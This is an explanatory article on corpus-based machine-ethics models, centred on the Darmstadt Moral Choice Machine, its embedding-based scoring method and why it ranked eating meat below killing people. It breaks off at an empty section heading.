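# Counterintuitive moral rankings from models that learn ethics from text

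## How a model can learn moral verdicts from text

A corpus-based ethics model is an AI system that draws its moral verdicts from patterns in a body of text, or corpus, rather than from rules its designers wrote. The best-known example is the Moral Choice Machine, which researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt presented in 2019 and extended in 2020. It scored eating meat as worse than killing people.

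The researchers at Darmstadt did not choose that ranking; their system derived it from text. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) argue that people's moral choices leave "accurate imprints" in their writing, which a program can recover. Much of the system's output fits this claim. For example, it gives killing time a good score and killing people a bad one. Its score for eating meat fits poorly, at least in most people's view. The error could come from the text, the way the model represents text, or the arithmetic that turns the representation into a score. The score may also not be an error, since common moral opinion has been wrong before.

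### Top-down and bottom-up machine ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral judgement into computers, and Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and their co-authors divided it into two strategies. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) describes a top-down design as one in which a comprehensive ethical theory determines how the whole system evaluates an action. That theory might be utilitarianism, which tells an agent to do whatever produces the most well-being, or even Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. The designer has to decide whose theory to use, and the machine has to calculate consequences and settle conflicts between rules. A bottom-up design begins without a theory. The system learns, develops or evolves, and the moral goal "functions more as an ideal to be discovered". Wallach worries that such learning is slow and that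 nobody knows quite what goal to set for it. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, early work was mostly top-down, whereas researchers who train agents by reward now tend to follow no particular moral theory. Wallach pictured a bottom-up machine as an agent that tries out courses of action and earns rewards for the praiseworthy ones. Corpus-based models learn from things people have written instead, but they still count as bottom-up. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses the label for systems that learn everyday morality from large collections of human judgements. If a top-down system gives a verdict that looks absurd, an engineer can trace it to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible with a model that learned from text because it has no such rule.

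### Words as lists of numbers

A program needs text in numerical form before it can find moral patterns in it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) explains that a program builds a word's embedding, roughly, by adding up the word's relationships to the words around it everywhere it occurs. The paper uses GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings trained on about 840 billion words of web text, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million words.

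Two numbers per word are enough to show the geometry. Take an invented corpus and count how often each of four words turns up near "party" and near "police":

| Word | Near "party" | Near "police" |
|---|---|---|
| joy | 5 | 0 |
| prison | 0 | 5 |
| hug | 4 | 3 |
| murder | 5 | 12 |

Each row is a small embedding, and one can draw it as an arrow on graph paper. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To get it, multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

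cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

The arrow for "hug" has length √(4² + 3²) = 5. Its similarity to "joy" is (4×5 + 3×0) / (5×5) = 0.80, and its similarity to "prison" is (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 0.60. The arrow for "murder" has length 13, which gives 25/65 = 0.38 for "joy" and 60/65 = 0.92 for "prison". An arrow's length does not affect its similarity to other arrows, so a word with counts of 40 and 30 would get the same results as "hug". Similarity ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). It is never negative when computed from counts, but it can be with real embeddings because they can contain negative numbers.

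Real embeddings also lack column headings. The 300 numbers come out of training, and nobody decides what each one stands for. The same is true of sentence embeddings. The Moral Choice Machine uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns any sentence into a list of 512 numbers.

A single cosine similarity is hard to interpret. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that for some simple linear models the similarities are not unique, so the data do not determine how alike two items are. In other linear models the similarities depend on regularisation, a penalty that engineers add during training for different reasons. The proofs cover only linear models, but the paper warns that the same thing may happen less visibly in the deep networks behind sentence embeddings. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already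 conceded that distances between embeddings "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation", so they compared whole groups of words and attached no meaning to any one distance.

### From stereotypes to moral norms

The comparison they devised copies a psychological experiment. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and the experimenter measures how much faster they go when two ideas share a key. In the original 1998 study 32 participants paired flowers with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, more quickly than the reverse. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, brought to a wide audience, puts cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones,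 the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

With "joy" as the only pleasant word and "prison" as the only unpleasant one, the invented corpus above gives "hug" a score of 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20 and "murder" a score of 0.38 − 0.92 = −0.54. The real test uses about 25 words on each side, since most words have several meanings and a single pair would be noisy. It then takes two groups of target words, X and Y, and reports an effect size:

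effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The largest possible value is 2. To test whether chance could explain a result, the experimenter reshuffles the words into random groups of equal size and counts how often the difference exceeds the original.

The effect size was 1.50 for flowers against insects and 1.53 for musical instruments against weapons. It was 1.41 for European American against African American first names, with the European American names nearer to the pleasant words, and 1.81 for the link between men's names and careers and between women's names and family. A second set of embeddings, trained on news articles, also showed large effects. On a related measure, the nearness of 50 occupation words to female words correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in those occupations, as recorded in US labour statistics.

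So the same formula detected a harmless taste, a racial prejudice and an employment figure, and nothing in the arithmetic distinguishes them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice as harmful bias and hold that it can be identified only by its consequences. They infer that no purely algorithmic method can remove it.

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) built on the same finding in *The Moral Choice Machine*. They proposed that if text carries stereotypes about who does which job, it may also carry norms about what people should and should not do. They replaced the flowers and insects with verbs, then moved from single words to questions and answers about actions. This is plausible, because people use very different words when they write about murder than when they write about hugs. But moral scores lack the outside check that occupation scores had, which was government data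 on, for example, how many plumbers are women. A high correlation with the facts, the best evidence in the stereotype work, therefore has no direct counterpart for morals. The word lists are also a problem, because the unpleasant set in the WEAT experiments includes "murder" and "abuse" but also "sickness", "poverty" and "vomit", which are bad but not morally wrong.

### Three families of model

Embedding models such as the Moral Choice Machine learn how people use language, without training on actions labelled right or wrong. The researcher then applies a readout, a procedure that turns the model's internal representation into a moral score. The Moral Choice Machine's readout measures whether a question such as "Should I kill?" is closer to a "yes" answer or a "no" answer. The moral content of the score therefore comes entirely from the text and the choice of readout.

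Other models train directly on moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and trained it on 1.7 million examples of everyday situations with judgements from crowdworkers. These judgements state moral opinions outright, and the model has to extend them to new cases. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that even if a model perfectly learned the probability of each judgement given each situation, the most one could reasonably expect is for it to reproduce the answers that polling the people who wrote the judgements would give.

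Researchers get moral verdicts from general language models, the systems behind chatbots, by asking them to judge an action or choose between two outcomes. These models have no special moral module. They learn from enormous amounts of text and then from further training that shapes how they answer, so their verdicts reflect both what people wrote and what their developers rewarded. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put ethical questions to models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and found broadly similar judgements that stressed avoiding harm and being fair.

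### What a moral number could mean

A moral score from any of these families needs a definition, because it could represent a verdict (whether an action is wrong), a measure of agreement (the share of people who call it wrong), or a measure of severity (how wrong it is). These three are easily confused. Jentzsch and colleagues first say they want to find out whether an action is right or wrong in itself, which is a verdict, but then define their target as "the general social acceptance of actions", which is a measure of agreement.

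Killing, theft and rudeness show how far apart these can come. The percentages and severity scores in this table are invented, but none is far-fetched:

| Action | Verdict | Share who call it wrong | Severity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | wrong | 88% | 99 |
| Stealing a bicycle | wrong | 95% | 45 |
| Being rude to a waiter | wrong | 98% | 10 |

Killing gets the lowest agreement because some people think of self-defence, war or a dying patient who asks for help. Hardly anyone can think of a good excuse for being rude to a waiter. The verdicts are identical, but ranking the acts by agreement exactly reverses their order by severity. If users mistook the agreement score for severity, a model that had learned agreement perfectly would therefore appear to rank rudeness as worse than killing.

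The meaning of the Moral Choice Machine's ranking also depends on what its scores measure. If they are verdicts, two negative scores mean only that both actions are wrong, and there is no ranking. If they measure agreement, they imply that more people condemn eating meat than condemn killing, which a survey could easily refute. Most readers take the ranking to mean that eating meat is worse than killing, but it means this only if the scores measure severity.

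The families differ in how close they come to measuring severity. Training labels often record only a verdict. Talat and colleagues report that in one step of the Delphi project, three annotators voted and the majority won, so a two-to-one split produced the same label as a unanimous vote. A language model, by contrast, will give a severity score on request. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) asked two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate how wrong each of ten acts seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The acts came from the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of common moral rules, and in each of 12,000 conversations the user first seemed to belong to one of twenty professions. Gemini's average rating for killing was 99.5. GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing,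 especially when the user seemed to be a judge, a debt collector or a repossession agent, and its average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points across professions. Asking clearly about severity evidently does not guarantee a believable ranking, even from a model that has had far more training than a sentence encoder. However, these are small models that answer without working through a problem first, and the researchers do not extend the result to language models in general.

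### Descriptive and normative claims

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes descriptive claims, about how people make moral decisions, from normative claims, about how we should act. "Most Americans think lying to a friend is wrong" is descriptive, and its truth doesn't depend on whether lying is wrong, while "Lying to a friend is wrong" is normative. Corpus-based models learn from descriptive material, and Jiang and colleagues call Delphi's training examples "descriptive judgments". Talat and colleagues reply that the output is still normative, because moral judgements are prescriptions, and a system that judges any situation typed into it is prescribing whatever its makers intended. They add that disagreement is useful data for describing moral opinion, but that a source of guidance cannot both condemn and permit the same act. A defender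 of Delphi could answer that only the phrasing is at fault, and that the same model might report "most annotators would call this wrong". That would be an honest description if the model predicted the annotators well, but Delphi's actual answers, such as "It's bad" and "you shouldn't", don't mention the annotators.

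## How the Moral Choice Machine ranked eating meat as worse than killing people

The Moral Choice Machine gives each action a separate moral score, and a ranking appears only when someone sorts the scores. The Darmstadt group published these scores in three papers. Jentzsch and colleagues introduced the method in early 2019 and tested it on single verbs such as "smile" and "murder". *BERT has a Moral Compass*, a December 2019 preprint by Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, added scores for short phrases such as "eat meat". The well-known ranking comes from the 2020 article by Schramowski and colleagues, which has the longest list of phrases.

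### From an action to a score

The input is a verb or a phrase that begins with one. A program inserts it into ten question templates, each with a positive and a negative answer that don't name the action. For example, "Should I …?" has the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not", while "Is it polite to …?" has "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not".

The Universal Sentence Encoder then turns the question and its two answers into embeddings. It comes in two versions, and the group used the simpler one for its basic scores. This version averages the embeddings of the sentence's words and of each pair of neighbouring words, then passes the average through a neural network that outputs the 512 numbers (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018, *Universal Sentence Encoder*). The other version is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. It needs more computing power, and Schramowski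 and colleagues found that using it changed the moral scores only slightly.

Finally, the program computes two cosine similarities and subtracts one from the other:

score for one question = cos(yes answer, question) − cos(no answer, question)

The Moral Choice Machine is based on the assumption that a fitting answer lies closer to its question than an unfitting one. A positive result means the question is closer to the yes answer than to the no answer.

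The group noticed that "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it recommended to …?" can give different results for the same action, so they averaged over ten questions. The table below uses the action "interrupt a friend" as an example, with the real questions but invented numbers.

| Question | Similarity to yes | Similarity to no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it okay to …? | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Should I …? | 0.47 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
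| Shall I …? | 0.44 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| May I …? | 0.49 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Is it allowed to …? | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| Is it recommended to …? | 0.43 | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| Is it desired to …? | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Is it polite to …? | 0.45 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Is it good behaviour to …? | 0.46 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Is it exemplary to …? | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.01 |

The differences add up to −0.20, so the moral score is −0.020. The three questions about permission have positive differences, while the two about politeness and good behaviour account for more than half of the negative total. All ten questions have equal weight, so a question about manners counts as much as one about permission. That may be reasonable for interrupting a friend, but it is odd to judge killing people by whether it is polite.

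None of the ten questions asks how wrong an action is. A person might well answer "no" to all ten for both murder and jumping a queue, and those answers would not show which act was worse. If the machine scores one act lower than the other, the difference has to come from the geometry of the embeddings.

A little algebra shows how narrow that geometry is. Scale every arrow to length 1, which leaves cosine similarities unchanged, and call the question q, the yes answer y and the no answer n. The cosine similarity of two arrows is now the sum of the products of their matching numbers, written with a dot, so

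score for one question = y·q − n·q = (y − n)·q

Each template uses the same answers for every action, so the vector y − n is always the same too. It defines one fixed direction in a 512-dimensional space, and the score measures how far the question points along that direction. Anything else the encoder represents about killing or eating doesn't affect the score.

The formula also prevents the absolute value of a score from exceeding the length of y − n, which is √(2 − 2cos(y, n)). If "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not" had a similarity of 0.8, for instance, every score for that question would lie between −0.63 and +0.63. The scores the group published for the original encoder are much smaller, ranging from −0.076 to +0.036.

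### Validation on a hundred verbs

To test the method, Jentzsch and colleagues needed some actions that people approve of and some that they don't. They looked for these in a separate set of word embeddings, trained on Google News, instead of asking people to judge actions. They found about 20,000 verbs in it and calculated each verb's WEAT association, using lists of positive and negative words from earlier Implicit Association Tests. The 46 positive words include "honest" and "loyal" but also "diamond", "rainbow" and "vacation", and the 55 negative words mix crimes with misfortunes, as the original WEAT list did.

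The 50 verbs with the highest values became the approved list and the 50 with the lowest the disapproved list. The approved list includes "thank", "comfort" and "cherish", along with "brunch", "sightsee" and "twinkle". The disapproved list includes "murder", "torture" and "slander", but also "rot", "miscount", "suppurate" and "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame. The researchers say that exculpating is not bad behaviour in itself, yet they call the list "commonly agreed Don'ts". Seventeen of the hundred verbs, including "hug", "love", "murder" and "poison", also appear in the word lists used to sort the verbs, and a word has a similarity of 1 to itself.

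To check the sorting, the group looked up the verbs in AFINN, a published list that rates words from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The approved verbs averaged 1.12 and the disapproved ones −0.90, counting the 57 verbs missing from AFINN as 0. This confirms that the approved verbs have more pleasant associations, or higher valence, but it doesn't test whether they are morally better.

The Moral Choice Machine then scored all hundred verbs, and the approved ones scored higher on average. A two-sample t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation within each group, gave t = 10.20, far larger than expected by chance. The moral scores also correlated with the WEAT values at r = 0.73, where 1 would mean the points fall exactly on a rising straight line. Since the two measures use different embeddings trained on different texts, the researchers saw their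 agreement as support for "generally valid valuation in human text".

The papers print the scores on different scales. In 2019 Jentzsch and colleagues printed scores that match the sum over the ten questions, with "murder" at −0.515. *Developing a moral compass from human texts* (2019), the university's press text, also describes a sum. The 2020 tables give the average instead, with "murder" at −0.051, but the running text of the 2020 article still has the old summary figures. Most of those figures are converted correctly in the preprint.

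| Verbs | Mean, 2020 text | Mean, preprint | Standard deviation, 2020 text | Standard deviation, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | −0.188 | −0.018 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 50 approved | −0.007 | −0.001 | 0.18 | 0.190 |
| 50 disapproved | −0.369 | −0.037 | 0.17 | 0.017 |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. The preprint's 0.190 for the approved verbs must be a misprint for about 0.018, because the highest and lowest of all the verb scores are only 0.11 apart. The 2020 text wrongly gives the average for disapproved verbs as −0.369 instead of −0.037. This error makes the score for killing people, −0.047, look much milder than average when it is slightly worse.

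In the corrected figures, the dividing line between right and wrong is also at about −0.02 rather than zero, and even the approved verbs average just below zero. The invented score for interrupting a friend would fall on that line. If the scores in each list follow a bell curve, about 15% of the verbs in each list are on the wrong side of it.

A correlation of 0.73 sounds like good evidence that the machine can rank actions, but it mostly reflects the gap between the two lists. Suppose one threw away the WEAT values and kept only a label for each verb, "approved" or "disapproved". The correlation between this label and the moral scores follows from the t-test, which has 98 degrees of freedom (the number of verbs minus two):

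r = √(t² / (t² + 98)) = √(104 / 202) = 0.72

The crude label does almost as well as the full WEAT values. The researchers picked verbs only from the two extremes, so a system that could only tell nice verbs from nasty ones would get a high correlation even if it ordered the nasty ones at random. The validation therefore supports a coarse distinction between two groups. To show that eating meat is worse than killing people, the scores would have to be reliable within the disapproved group, and the correlation provides almost no evidence of that.

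The verb scores give reason for doubt. Among the disapproved verbs, "negative", which is rarely used as a verb, has the lowest score at −0.076. "Slander" has −0.060, "rot" −0.055 and "murder" −0.051. So "rot" scored worse than "murder" in the first published test, more than a year before the article that made the meat ranking known.

The group also tried the same subtraction on gender and occupation, where scores can be checked against facts. They asked questions such as "Was the plumber here today?" and compared "Yes, he was" with "Yes, she was". "Nurse" and "receptionist" were closer to the female answer, and "plumber" and "president" were closer to the male one. These results match familiar stereotypes, but unlike Caliskan and her co-authors, the group did not compare its scores with employment figures.

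### The scores for phrases

Single verbs leave out most of what matters morally, since "killing time" and "killing people" share a verb. Jentzsch and colleagues first tried longer phrases in 2019, using similarity without the subtraction. The closest answer to the question "What to put in the toaster?" was "bread" at 0.62, followed by "old pizza" at 0.49 and "my hamster" at 0.39. When they repeated the exercise for the 2020 article, they added "a sock", which scored 0.42. The order is sensible, but "my hamster" scored surprisingly close to "a sock".

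The later papers put phrases through the full ten-question procedure. Schramowski and colleagues list the 25 highest and the 25 lowest scores, and this is a selection from both ends:

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Trust a machine | −0.058 |
| Harm animals | −0.055 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
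| Marry a man | −0.047 |
| Be vegetarian | −0.046 |
| Eat bread | −0.041 |
| Go to church | −0.040 |
| Have a gun to kill people | −0.039 |
| Torture prisoners | +0.003 |
| Smile to a murderer | +0.006 |
| Kill time | +0.009 |
| Greet my friend | +0.036 |

Eating animal products has the lowest score. Killing people is tenth from the bottom, level with marrying a man and just above eating meat and pursuing the truth. Torturing prisoners scores slightly higher than the average verb on the approved list.

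Parts of the table make sense. Greeting and smiling are at the top, harming people is near the bottom, and killing time is well above killing people. The highest scores are mostly reasonable, apart from those for torturing prisoners and torturing oneself. Most of the counterintuitive rankings are among the low scores, where serious wrongs are mixed with ordinary meals and weddings.

The neighbouring scores are inconsistent with reading the table as a judgement in favour of animals. Being vegetarian scores almost as badly as eating meat, so the scores, taken literally, imply that people should do neither. Eating bread scores only 0.008 better than eating meat. Harming animals, presumably the reason eating them would be wrong, scores better than eating animal products.

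The ranking also appeared in a preprint before the article that made it known. The preprint gives "eat meat" a score of −0.049 and "kill people" a score of −0.047, the same figures as in 2020. The lowest score in its list is −0.068, for "be an asshole". It doesn't comment on "eat meat" scoring lower than "kill people". The preprint was meant to show that a newer encoder gave better results, and it included these scores for comparison.

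### How large the gaps are

Eating meat scores 0.002 lower than killing people, and eating animal products scores 0.014 lower. The scores of the disapproved verbs have a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the gap is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation for meat and about four fifths for animal products.

The standard deviation is not a margin of error, because the encoder always returns the same numbers for the same sentence. Running the test again would reproduce both gaps exactly, but changing the wording could alter them. An average gap of 0.002 over ten questions is a total of 0.02, so a shift of 0.02 on a single question would be enough to produce a tie. In the invented example above, the results for different questions were up to 0.11 apart. The published tables contain only the averages, so they don't show whether eating meat did worse than killing on most of the questions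 or much worse on one or two.

The phrasing of the action matters even more. Schramowski and colleagues report that "harm people" scores −0.058 and "harm good people" −0.035. Adding one adjective raised the score by 0.023, although harming good people is surely no better than harming people in general. That increase is larger than the difference between the scores for eating animal products and killing people. The method of reading the encoder also matters. When Schramowski and colleagues tried a different method in the preprint, the same encoder placed killing people well below eating meat.

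The difference between the scores for "eat meat" and killing people is probably too small to be meaningful, since it appears only in the third decimal place. The gap for "eat animal products" is harder to dismiss, though it is still smaller than the effect of one adjective. But a tie would be nearly as strange as the ranking, because almost everyone thinks killing people is enormously worse than eating a steak or a slice of bread. A measure of severity should put a wide gap between them, yet the machine scores killing people only 0.006 below eating bread.

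### What the researchers claimed and conceded

In the press text *Developing a moral compass from human texts*, the group said the system had developed a "human-like moral compass" by processing a large body of text. They also compared the method to a microscope for studying the moral values in a collection of writing. These are different claims, because people use a compass to decide where to go, whereas a tool that only describes what is in the text could give odd scores without misleading anybody about what to do.

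The descriptions of what the score measures also vary. Schramowski and colleagues say that they follow deontological ethics, which classes acts as required, forbidden or permitted. The score would then classify acts without measuring how right or wrong they are. Elsewhere they write that the higher the score, the more acceptable the behaviour. *The moral machine* (Fitzgeorge-Balfour, 2020), the publisher's press release, quotes Cigdem Turan, one of the researchers, as saying that the score gives "the degree of right from wrong". So readers who treat the scores as a scale of severity are following the researchers' own words. The press release does not mention the ranking of meat and killing.

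The order of the scores would matter if a machine acted on them. The group suggests making reinforcement learning safer by requiring the agent, which learns from rewards, to agree with the Moral Choice Machine. These scores might be good enough for telling greeting from harming, but an agent that had to choose between two bad options would need them to be in the right order.

In their 2020 article, Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of "totally different actions" is "questionable", giving the example that eating animal products scores lower than killing people. They propose further training on actions with labelled moral scores. They also ask why pursuing the truth should be bad and whether torturing prisoners can really be positive, and they find it "interesting" that marrying has a negative score. To explain the score for torturing oneself, they tentatively suggest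 that athletes put themselves through physical torture to win admiration.

The researchers have more confidence in comparisons that keep the verb and change the context. Only the context can account for a difference in ranking between such phrases. For "kill", the order from best to worst is kill time, kill a killer, kill mosquitos, kill, kill people. Having a gun to hunt animals ranks highest among the "have a gun" phrases, and having one to kill people ranks lowest. Helping coworkers ranks above helping a thief, and smiling to a friend ranks above smiling to a murderer.

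Even so, the rankings within a single verb are unreliable. "Eat dirt" ranks above "eat bread", although the abstract of the 2020 article cites the wrongness of eating dirt as something the machine has learned. "Torture prisoners" ranks above "torture my friend", and both rank above plain "torture". "Be a police officer" ranks first among the phrases with "be", ahead of "be a good person" and "be moral". The machine does get some rankings right, but the article presents these as examples and has no human ranking against which to count successes and failures.

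The concession is also hard to reconcile with the validation. The hundred verbs in the original test are totally different actions too, and the correlation of 0.73 depends on comparing verbs as different as "smile" and "murder". If every comparison between different verbs were questionable, the main evidence for the method would be too. A more careful claim would be that the scores can often separate very pleasant actions from very unpleasant ones but give little information about which of two unpleasant actions is worse. That would preserve the validation result but mean dropping the ranking of meat and killing.

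Schramowski and colleagues did not establish where the strange scores came from. They suggested examining the encoder's training text, a mixture of forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia, but the raw data was not public. Instead, they retrained the encoder on other texts, which changed many of the scores.

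## What the score measures instead of wrongness

The Darmstadt group's readout is public, unlike the encoder's training text, so anyone can compare it with the scores it produced. The words that name an action, the mix of questions, the averaging inside the encoder, the frequency of words and the weak effect of "not" could each make a score a worse measure of wrongness. None of them alone explains the meat ranking. But when the group kept the encoder and replaced the readout, killing people scored as far worse than eating meat.

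### Words and topics

The low score for eating bread counts against reading the meat score as concern for animals. The line between approved and disapproved verbs is at about −0.02. Bread is 0.021 below that line and meat is 0.029 below it, so whatever lowers the score for bread could account for nearly three quarters of meat's distance from the line. The verb "eat" isn't the whole cause, because the 2020 article ranks eating chocolate, fruit and vegetables above eating bread.

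Phrases about marriage score just as low. Seven of the 25 lowest are about marrying or remarrying, with scores between −0.047 and −0.039. Of the 25 highest, five are about travelling and three are "kill time", "steal time" and "waste time". The high scores for "steal time" and "waste time" suggest that the word "time" raises a score regardless of the verb, which could explain the machine's best-known success, telling killing time from killing people.

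A word's effect on the score depends on the words around it, though. Cuddling a prisoner scores lower than cuddling a friend, while torturing prisoners scores higher than torturing a friend. If "prisoner" added or subtracted a fixed amount, it would have shifted both scores in the same direction.

Topics also moved together when the group retrained the encoder on old books. With books from 1510 to 1699, eating animal products had the lowest score, at −0.096, followed by eating meat, drinking water and eating vegetables. In those books the words for "eat" and "animal products" never occur together within two consecutive sentences. The books can hardly have condemned the practice in those terms, so the score must come from neighbouring topics or from the encoder's earlier training. Few people would conclude from these scores that the period disapproved of drinking water, and the score for eating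 meat should be read with the same caution.

### Ten questions, mostly one pair of answers

A person who answered the ten questions about eating bread would probably say yes to "Is it okay to …?", "May I …?" and "Is it allowed to …?", but might well say no to "Is it exemplary to …?". Greeting a friend would get ten yeses. Because the questions mix permission, politeness and recommendation, ordinary acts score lower than friendly ones, which may partly explain why bread, marriage and church are so far below greetings. It doesn't explain why they are so close to killing people, which would get ten noes.

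The answers vary less than the questions. Seven of the ten questions, including those about permission, politeness and good behaviour, have the same pair of answers, "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not". Scale all embeddings to length 1, as before, and write d for the embedding of "Yes, it is" minus the embedding of "No, it is not". The overall score is then

score = 0.7 × (d · average of the seven questions) + 0.1 × (sum of the scores for "Should I …?", "Shall I …?" and "May I …?")

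70% of the weight is on a single direction, from "No, it is not" to "Yes, it is". Neither sentence contains a moral word. The direction reflects every difference between them that the encoder represents, including agreement versus refusal and possibly length, since one has four words and the other three. The readout works only if questions about wrong acts happen to lie closer to the "no" end. They mostly do, since greeting and harming were separated, but nothing ensures that an act's position along the direction matches how wrong it is.

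### Adding kind words

The Darmstadt group discovered that one can fool the machine with compliments. They started from "harm people" and kept adding pleasant adjectives:

| Phrase | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.026 |
| Harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.021 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | +0.019 |

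The last score would fit between travelling to Germany (+0.021) and travelling to Finland (+0.018). The adjectives make the victims more likeable but the act no better, so the rise must come from the adjectives' pleasant associations, which means the machine partly measures valence.

This is easy because the encoder averages single words and neighbouring pairs. "Is it okay to harm people?" has six words, so "harm" is one sixth of the single-word average. The longest version has fourteen words, so "harm" falls to one fourteenth, while seven pleasant adjectives make up half. The pair "harm people" also disappears once an adjective separates the two words. That may be why the first adjective raised the score by 0.023 and the next two by only 0.009 and 0.005.

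Averaging is a weaker explanation for the meat ranking, because "eat meat" and "kill people" are equally long and contain no adjectives. The transformer version of the encoder, which doesn't average words in this way, also gave only slightly different scores. However, a slight difference could still be larger than the 0.002 between meat and killing, and the group doesn't report whether the compliments work on the transformer.

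Other language models of the time had a similar weakness. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) asked models to complete sentences such as "Birds can …". The larger version of BERT answered "fly", but it answered "talk" when the prompt was "Talk? Birds can …". The model's answer followed a stray word that a person would ignore, much as the moral score follows the adjectives.

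### Common and rare words

Cosine similarity is known to underestimate how similar uses of a common word are in meaning. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that share a word and compared BERT's embeddings of that word with human judgements of whether its meaning was the same. For the most frequent tenth of the words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of the pairs, while a rule based on cosine similarity did so in 25%. The underestimate remained after the researchers accounted for common words having more meanings. The embeddings of a common word spread over a larger region than those of a rare one, which the researchers suggest is the cause.

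The Moral Choice Machine subtracts one similarity from another, which doesn't always cancel such distortions. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, studied a score with the same form: a word's average similarity to female words such as "she" minus its average similarity to male words such as "he". They shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, and so removes any gender bias. The score still showed a bias, which leaned more towards male the more frequent a word was, probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million times. Valentini and colleagues expect the same problem with any topic if the two sets of reference words differ in frequency.

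In the Moral Choice Machine the reference texts are the yes and no answers, and "no" and "not" are far more common in print than "yes". If the frequency effect carried over from words to sentences, actions with common names would score closer to the no answer. Eating bread and going to church fit this prediction. But "go to school", "talk to a friend" and "have fun" also consist of common words, and they are among the 25 highest phrases. Among single verbs, uncommon ones appear at both ends, with "sightsee" and "serenade" near the top and "slander" and "slur" near the bottom. So frequency doesn't determine the order of the list, but it could still shift a score by a few thousandths, which would be enough to produce the meat ranking. Retraining the encoder on shuffled text would show whether it does, and the Darmstadt group mentions permuting a corpus as possible future work.

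### How little "not" changes

The readout depends on the contrast between a positive and a negative answer, so it matters how well an encoder represents negation. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly". In most of their tests on five models, negating the sentence hardly changed the ranking of possible completions (correlations above 0.85). They then trained BERT from scratch on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about an invented world, in which 200 subjects had properties such as good or bad. It got 90% of the sentences from its training right but only 20% of new ones. After further training on sentences labelled "true" or "false", it judged all the new sentences correctly. The Darmstadt group reports the same weakness in its own system but gives no figures.

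Newer encoders still have the problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. The similarity between the sentence and its negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. Among pairs in a larger set that people had rated as roughly similar in meaning, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner about half the time. Topic and sentence structure seem to affect the similarity score more than whether the sentence affirms or denies something.

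The more similar the two answers to a moral question are, the narrower the range of its possible scores. This would not change the order of the scores if they all shrank by the same factor. But when negation accounts for less of the difference between the answers, incidental differences, such as the extra word, account for more of it and can affect the order more.

An embedding can contain information that has only a weak effect on similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which examines models that embed both images and text, finds that adding "not" to a concept shifts its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. It concludes that the embedding contains the negation and that the failure is "at the interface level". Cao reaches a similar view of text encoders, after improving their handling of negation without retraining them, by giving more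 weight to the numbers that carry it. The same could be true of the difference between killing people and eating meat, and in 2019 the Darmstadt group published the numbers needed to check this.

### A different readout of the same encoder

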